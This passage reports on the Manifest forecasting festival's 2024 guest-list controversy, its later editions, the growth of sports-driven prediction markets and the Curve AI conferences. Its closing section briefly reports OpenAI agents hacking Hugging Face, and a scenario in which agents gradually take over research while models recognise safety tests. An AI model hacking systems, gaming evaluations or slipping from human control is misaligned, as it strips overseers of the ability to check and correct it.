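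Erich Grunewald pointed out that inviting several flat-earthers or vaccine sceptics would cause a row too, even though their beliefs exclude nobody. Millwood agreed that conferences should not invite vaccine sceptics, but his reason was that they tend to be dishonest in practice. He would happily hear someone argue in good faith that the new malaria vaccines are not worth their cost. So even by his account, organisers also have to judge a guest's honesty.

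### A guest, a ticket-holder and a landlord

Lukas Finnveden noticed that Chen had described all 57 people listed on the website as speakers, although Hanania had not given a talk. He proposed that the organisers stop listing people who rudely seek out controversy and let them buy tickets like anyone else. Hanania could then still have said whatever he liked at Manifest, but the organisers would not have advertised him as someone worth coming to meet.

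Chen corrected the word to "special guests" but did not think the distinction mattered much. Some special guests, including Yudkowsky, had paid for their tickets, and only 10 to 15 received help with housing or travel. But he also said that the organisers chose special guests because they were notable people attendees would like to meet, gave them different-coloured badges and offered them places at a Saturday night dinner. Those details support Finnveden, because they show that the title was an honour. According to David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises effective altruism on his blog, the organisers had compromised once before by turning Hanania's 2023 speaking invitation into a book signing after protests.

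Finnveden's proposal was about the easiest concession to make. It would not have satisfied everyone, since Hanania could still have had the conversation that Isa overheard. But it might have changed who bought tickets, if the attendee who wrote the review was right that provocative guests attract their own audience.

Lighthaven was one step further removed. Chen had asked people not to blame it, and a commenter called calebp thought that an invitation to an event at a commercial venue created little association with effective altruism. A hotel that rents out its ballroom is normally responsible for the building and the safety of the people in it, while the customer chooses the speakers. Lightcone is less neutral than a hotel because it gives discounts to events it considers good for the world, but it made a profit on Manifest, so the booking alone was not an endorsement. Lightcone chose the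 guests for its own event, LessOnline, and is responsible for those choices.

To deal with threats and harassment, Chen's team hired guards for the entrance, appointed two people to handle complaints and kept a short list of people barred for past misconduct. But the critics mostly described things people had said, not threats or harassment.

### Truth-seeking and reputation

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had attended LessOnline but not Manifest, strongly opposed attempts to police organisers' guest lists. He argued that a community which admits only people who respect every taboo will lose its most original thinkers and those who defend open inquiry on principle. He added that taboos tend to spread because people can win arguments by appealing to them. He cited Scott Alexander's advice to "rule thinkers in, not out", meaning that one good idea can make a person worth hearing despite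 many bad ones.

Ngo also made a strategic argument. He expected the struggle for power over AI to become too complicated for effective altruists to handle well, so he thought they should rely on their comparative advantage in finding out what is true. Wei Dai replied that a comparative advantage is only useful if others are willing to trade. If everyone else shunned effective altruists for stating politically awkward truths, their discoveries would help nobody. He compared Ngo's plan to a country losing a war, deciding that its people make better scholars than soldiers, and moving its defence budget to the universities.

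Ngo answered that the greatest achievements usually come from people naturally suited to the work, so truth-seekers who took up politics would probably be mediocre at it. He did not want public debates on the most inflammatory subjects. He expected the movement to do most of its good through fairly uncontroversial ideas, which it would find more easily if it did not frighten people off. Dai found this last point reasonable and thought a little more truth-seeking than there was at the time would be best.

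The commenter Arthropod asked why so many people associated racism with truth-seeking. Kaufman acknowledged that someone might reach a racist belief by following evidence regardless of the social consequences, but said that most people get there through ordinary stereotyping, so holding such a belief is usually not a sign of braver inquiry. He had chosen not to investigate genetic differences between groups himself, partly because he saw little value in the answer. He also thought the public evidence was lopsided, since people who reach the taboo conclusion tend to keep quiet. ZachWeems, who had looked into the question, reported no sign of a genetic gap in intelligence between large populations. He argued that natural selection would have favoured intelligence everywhere, and that geneticists would probably have noticed a major difference by now.

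Another commenter, timunderwood, thought the social consensus against human biodiversity (HBD) was stronger than the evidence justified, and wanted opponents of HBD to refute its proponents on the merits or let them speak. David T replied, "You don't pick truth when you pick your speaker lineup, you pick your audience," and said that scientists don't rush to debate creationists either.

The truth-seeking argument fits Manifest less well than its defenders thought. The organisers said they had not invited anyone to speak about race and IQ, so the festival provided no public opportunity to test those claims. People who wanted to discuss them apparently did so late at night with like-minded people, where an informed opponent was less likely to challenge a mistaken claim. Ngo's argument about losing original thinkers is still relevant, but it has to be based on what each guest contributed on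 other subjects.

### Keeping a distance from the rationalists

The attendee who reviewed the festival wanted "a stronger separation between EA and rationalism". The reviewer thought effective altruists should hold themselves to a higher standard and press the rationalists, as far as they could, not to give a platform to people with extreme ideas, because outsiders would otherwise blame effective altruism for events like Manifest.

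Chen thought Manifest was mostly not an effective altruist event, and guessed that 15% to 25% of attendees identified with the movement. But he described himself, Weinberg and Munn as proud effective altruists who had pledged to give part of their income to charity. A complete break with LessWrong would not have prevented the invitations, because effective altruists issued many of them. It would also be hard to arrange because, as the reviewer acknowledged, the two communities overlap heavily among people working on AI safety.

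Young thought a movement more worried about giving offence would have been slower to take up animal welfare and the risks of AI. Jason replied that outsiders had found those subjects weird or pointless, and that they react quite differently to scientific racism.

People also disagreed about whether to discuss the matter on the forum at all. calebp argued that the discussion itself tied effective altruism to Hanania, and that perhaps ten times as many people in the movement had heard of his invitation as would have otherwise. Guy Raveh, who thought the movement had a racist element, found the discussion more damning than the festival. Jason replied that outsiders take silence for consent, and that once people on the forum were defending the invitations, or scientific racism itself, criticism was the only way left to limit the damage. Silence might have worked before the Guardian's article,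 but it had little chance afterward.

### Later reflections

Thorstad took a harder line than most of the forum's critics. His blog series on HBD, which he treats as the latest form of race science, has one part on the festivals of 2023 and 2024, another on Hanania and a fourth on Alexander. He considers it harmful to debate race science as well as to promote it. He therefore disagrees with Ngo and with those who would accept a careful session on the subject led by a considerate speaker. Evan Gaensbauer (2024) shared the part on Alexander, *Human Biodiversity (Part 4: Astral Codex Ten)*, on the EA Forum in November. He remarked that HBD was not a usual subject for effective altruists but had long interested prominent people in or near the movement. In later comments, Thorstad added speakers from subsequent festivals to the list of those he found objectionable.

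Chen returned to the subject in *Austin Chen on Winning, Risk-Taking, and FTX*, a podcast interview published in April 2025. He and the hosts, Elizabeth and Timothy, talked mostly about how much risk is acceptable, and he argued that Sam Bankman-Fried should be "freed and put back to work". When Elizabeth shared the episode on LessWrong, Chen commented that it had dwelt on his weirder and more controversial choices.

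Chen conceded that Manifest's choice of speakers had probably led some people who wanted to argue about race to think "this is the conference for me", and he still worried that more sensitive people would stop coming. The anonymous reviewer had made a similar claim about the audience. In Hanania's favour, Chen said that Hanania had been growing as a person and had recently supported a shrimp welfare charity.

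A critic on the EA Forum answered that nobody had accused Hanania of racism against shrimp. The critic also objected to the word "sensitive" because it treats racism as offensive rather than harmful. Chen agreed that Hanania's rejection of his earlier views would have been a better example of growth. He also agreed that racism does harm, but he could not see where that harm was happening in his own community and did not think he was well placed to work on it.

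He also said that he knew "approximately nothing" about HBD and had chosen each speaker for some other topic. He was open to the criticism that he should have looked further into the effects of his invitations, although he felt this was an unusual thing to ask of someone so busy. That excuse might have been adequate in 2023, but by the time he offered it, he had been answering objections to Hanania for more than a year and was preparing another festival.

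## The festivals of 2025 and 2026

The third Manifest took place at Lighthaven from 6 to 8 June 2025, and the fourth from 12 to 14 June 2026. In 2025 David Chee of Manifold was head organiser and Rachel Weinberg was lead organiser. Manifest's website listed Austin Chen, who had invited most of the special guests in 2024, only as an adviser, and no longer listed Saul Munn. For 2026 the organisers expected 500 to 650 people, roughly as many as attended in 2024.

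The organisers described the festival more loosely over time. In 2024 they said it was for "forecasting and prediction markets", and in 2025 for "forecasts, markets, and novel ideas". When they announced the 2026 edition, they called it "ostensibly about prediction markets, but secretly about connecting with old friends". That description also fits the 2025 programme. Laura Deming spoke about reversible cryopreservation, Aella helped lead a session on how to be hot, and an anonymous professional gambler talked about gambling for a living. The programme also included a prediction-market game show called Nash Pit, a poker tournament with former professionals, and a "hot seat" with niacin, a vitamin that makes people flush.

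The Night Market on the Friday evening was free and open to anyone. At earlier markets, people had traded skills, crafts and books, and somebody had offered the right to choose a baby's middle name. In 2025 and 2026 the organisers combined it with a career fair, where sponsors could look for staff. LessOnline and Summer Camp again preceded the festival in 2026, and people who bought tickets to all three saved $350. Manifest (2026) also offered tickets in Manifold's Mana Shop, presumably for play money, so a good enough forecaster could have won admission.

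### The guest list after the dispute

The 2025 website advertised 51 people, compared with 57 in 2024. Sixteen had attendance markets beside their names, and the other 35 appeared under the heading "Plus good odds on". Critics had objected to eight of the 2024 guests. Of these, Robin Hanson was among the sixteen, and Richard Hanania and Stephen Hsu were in the longer list. The other five, Simone and Malcolm Collins, Jonathan Anomaly, Razib Khan and Brian Chau, were not listed. The longer list also included Cremieux, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about genetics and IQ.

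The list changed, but the organisers still advertised the guest who had caused the most argument, and they had not adopted Lukas Finnveden's suggestion that people like Hanania should buy tickets like anyone else. The five missing names are harder to interpret, since the organisers may have decided not to invite them, or the guests may have been busy or unwilling to come.

The organisers named no guests for 2026 when they began selling tickets in April. They mentioned eight talks from the year before, none of them by Hanania or Hsu. They promised "well-curated attendees" and "clear community guidelines", because past attendees had said they valued these, and asked readers to help find "stellar, thoughtful, kind humans". In 2024, Chen had also talked about inviting kind people. The announcement did not mention the dispute or specify whom the organisers would turn away.

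### AI on the programme

The organisers highlighted sixteen sessions in Manifest's *Schedule* for 2025, and four of them were about AI. The most combative was "Nate Soares and Emmett Shear Fight About AI", on the Sunday. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Shear co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly chief executive of OpenAI in 2023. His company, Softmax, works on AI that would learn to cooperate with others as part of a group. Soares and Shear disagree about whether training can make a very capable system care about people, or only make it behave as if it did while it is weak. Shear also gave a talk on the history of predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by constantly predicting what its senses will report.

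On the Saturday, Noam Brown of OpenAI, who had earlier built programs that beat professional poker players, spoke about teaching language models to reason. Scott Alexander's talk was called "Forecasting Transformative AI Using The Book Of Revelation". The title was presumably a joke, though two months earlier he had helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed and serious scenario in which AI might kill everyone within a few years.

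Other sessions were about AI already in use. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic and Ben Cohen of Substack discussed how AI was changing the hiring of programmers and other technical staff. Alexander discussed writing and "slop", the usual word for bad AI-generated text, with the essayist Gwern Branwen, the novelist Alexander Wales and Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee.

### Sponsors and sports betting

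Polymarket was the headline sponsor in 2025. Substack and Kalshi were in the next tier, followed by Bayes Labs and Sovereign, and then Elicit, Futuur and Metagame. Polymarket, Kalshi and Sovereign had also sponsored the first festival. The 2025 site listed only companies, whereas in 2024 Manifest had also thanked twelve individual supporters, including Soares. The organisers named no sponsors in their April 2026 announcement but promised that the sponsors' presence would be "thoughtful".

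The two exchanges had meanwhile become very different businesses. In January 2026 Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that monthly trading on prediction markets had grown from millions of dollars to billions. Gouker (2026) reports in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* that Kalshi alone handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026. About $68 billion of that was in parlays, which combine several bets and pay out only if all of them win.

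Most of this growth came from sports. Alexander put sports at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. The main reason is that American states regulate sportsbooks, while an event contract is a derivative regulated by the federal CFTC. Levine (2026), in *Predicting the Big Game*, quotes two Bloomberg reporters who describe Kalshi and its rivals as a new way to bet on sports that bypasses the states' rules. Alexander adds that American regulators tolerated sports contracts but disliked "insensitive" ones, such as bets on wars. Polymarket could offer those because it operated offshore.

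Alexander had promoted prediction markets for years, and he now regrets some of the results. "Insofar as my advocacy helped make this possible, I am bad," he wrote. His excuse is that in 2021 it seemed implausible that a government would keep its restrictions on sports gambling but exempt prediction markets from them. The 2025 festival had already included a panel on the subject, called "Has Trading and Gambling Gone Too Far in the US".

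The exchanges' investors defend the platforms as "truth machines", according to Fortune (2026), arguing that people who stake money on political and economic events should forecast them better than polls or pundits do. Alexander partly agrees. When protests broke out in Iran, Polymarket gave a 20% chance that Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, would be out of power by the end of the month. Alexander found this useful and probably about as accurate as anyone could manage. But he had predicted that such markets would revolutionise society, and he did not feel that they had.

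A study in Asterisk (2026) tested the investors' argument with trading data. Its author built Google's internal prediction market, was later chief technology officer of Metaculus, and now runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. He took about 194,000 markets from Kalshi and Polymarket, discarded categories such as sports, and used his company's software to identify markets that could help people who weren't betting. He sorted the remaining 6,797 by possible use.

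| Possible use | Markets | Money traded | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching risks, such as wars | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Traders arrive only once a story is already big |
| Planning for changes in policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | A few famous questions attract most of the money |
| Interpreting economic news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | 85% is on US interest rates, which others already forecast |
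| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | Two thirds is speculation about the Epstein files |
| Learning something new about AI | some dozens | $25 million | The questions are short-term, and a popularity vote settles some of them |

Trading in these markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and had slipped to about $466 million by early 2026. Their accuracy stopped improving in early 2025. Gamblers who came for the football have therefore not moved on to questions about public health, though optimists had hoped they would. Kalshi had tried such questions during the pandemic, but they attracted only about $8,000 each. Traders on one of them put the chance that German Covid cases would pass a certain level at 3%, a week before the Omicron variant pushed cases over it.

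The author has a commercial interest in finding that markets fall short, and someone else might categorize them differently. But Kalshi's trading in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $47 billion a month, roughly a hundred times his figure for useful markets on both sites. No plausible change to his categories would close that gap. Gouker does report that contracts on subjects other than sports rose from 15% to about 30% of trading at the broker Robinhood between the second and third quarters. But the football World Cup made June Robinhood's busiest month, so part of the change may only reflect the sporting calendar.

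Large bets can also damage the information they depend on. Polymarket ran a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which it would settle using maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a respected research group. A few hours before the deadline, the institute's map showed a Russian advance that had not happened. The advance disappeared from the map after Polymarket paid out on "yes". The institute called the edit unapproved and dismissed a member of staff. Alexander tells the story reluctantly, because Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and a few are bound to go wrong. That is a reasonable defence of Polymarket's record, but people who never bet also relied on the map.

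### What the markets were supposed to do

Alexander thinks the strongest argument for prediction markets is conditional markets, in which people bet on what will happen if someone makes a particular decision. Hanson designed a system of government around conditional markets, called futarchy, in which voters choose goals and traders bet on which policies would achieve them. He spoke at the 2025 festival on whether futarchy could fix culture.

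Suppose that one market forecasts economic growth if the Democrats win an election, and another forecasts it if the Republicans do. The gap between the two prices ought to show which party would be better for the economy, but Alexander explains why it may not. In his example there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the vote. Growth would be 3 points higher under the Democrats either way: 5% against 2% without oil, and 10% against 7% with it. But an oil boom would help the Republicans, who are in office, and raise their chance of winning from 50% to 90%. A Republican victory is therefore a sign that there is oil. The chance of oil and a Republican win together is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and traders who work through the other combinations in the same way will expect growth of

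Republicans: (0.225 × 7 + 0.375 × 2) / 0.6 ≈ 3.9%

Democrats: (0.025 × 10 + 0.375 × 5) / 0.4 ≈ 5.3%

The gap is only about 1.4 points, less than half of the true difference. Alexander proposes a second pair of markets, on what the first two prices will be on the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether someone has found the oil, so the prices will be 7% and 10% if someone has and 2% and 5% if not. The weighted averages are 3.25% for the Republicans and 6.25% for the Democrats, which gives the true difference of 3 points. The method still fails if something that traders don't know on that day affects both the vote and the economy.

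Metaculus has tried conditional questions, but according to Asterisk no institution has adopted them. Alexander suggests letting users of the real-money sites write their own questions, as Manifold does. He also considers whether the markets' real purpose was to lay the foundation for AI forecasters.

According to Asterisk, he supported that idea by citing the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 claim that AI might overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026. FutureSearch had put AI forecasters into a play-money market in January 2024, and its head writes that they did better than most of the human traders, even with language models that now seem primitive.

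The Asterisk writer expects chatbots to matter even more as a way of delivering forecasts, because people can ask them follow-up questions and discuss subjects too vague to bet on. He thinks most readers would prefer a chatbot's answer to Polymarket's "even if it is less accurate". That may well be true, but it is a worrying reason for a forecaster to welcome the change.

### The Curve

Weinberg is also one of the three founders of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank that runs The Curve, a yearly conference in Berkeley on how AI may transform society. For the first Curve, in November 2024, the organisers planned for 150 people and wanted both advocates of slowing AI down and advocates of progress, according to The Curve's *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*. Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025) puts attendance at 220. Manifund co-hosted the second conference, at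 Lighthaven in October 2025, and Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* puts its attendance at 350.

Manifest sells tickets to the public, while The Curve admits people by invitation, sometimes after an application, and picks them for a mixture of views and influence. Individual tickets for 2026 cost $450 to $1,200 depending on the date, with discounts for those who could not pay. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve* lists two members of Congress, the president of a large trade union and senior staff of the main AI companies among the speakers for 2026, as well as Alexander and Brown. It also lists Peter Wildeford, the forecaster who had stayed away from Manifest because of its guests. He now works on AI policy, so the subject is reason enough for him to come, but he evidently did not object to a conference from the same circle of organisers.

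*What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes the third Curve, held from 2 to 4 October 2026, as friendly on the surface, with "fear and dread bordering on panic" underneath. One cause was that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier that year. The head of one AI laboratory said the hack had made him substantially more worried about losing control.

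A panel on self-improving AI began with a scenario for 2027. Early in the year, AI agents write most of the code while people design the experiments. By the middle, the agents run most of the experiments and people read summaries, and by the end the agents set the research agenda, though nobody decides to hand over control. Meanwhile, safety tests become unreliable because the models recognise them. Most of the people Pariser spoke to seemed to accept this timetable and thought the process would begin in earnest within three to six months. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more cautious and guessed that a minimal form of superintelligence was perhaps five to ten years away. A friend of Pariser's at a major laboratory said the companies had plans for controlling their systems for the next 14 months, but nobody had a reasonable plan for after that.

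Much of the talk was therefore about slowing down. More than 1,300 people at the leading laboratories had signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that people at the conference were also discussing a newer idea, a limit on how intelligent a model may be.

The agreement on short timelines is weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisers choose people who already expect AI to transform the world. Many of the predictions were specific enough to check within a year or two. But much of the conference ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify the speaker, so nobody will be able to track how accurate most of the forecasters were.
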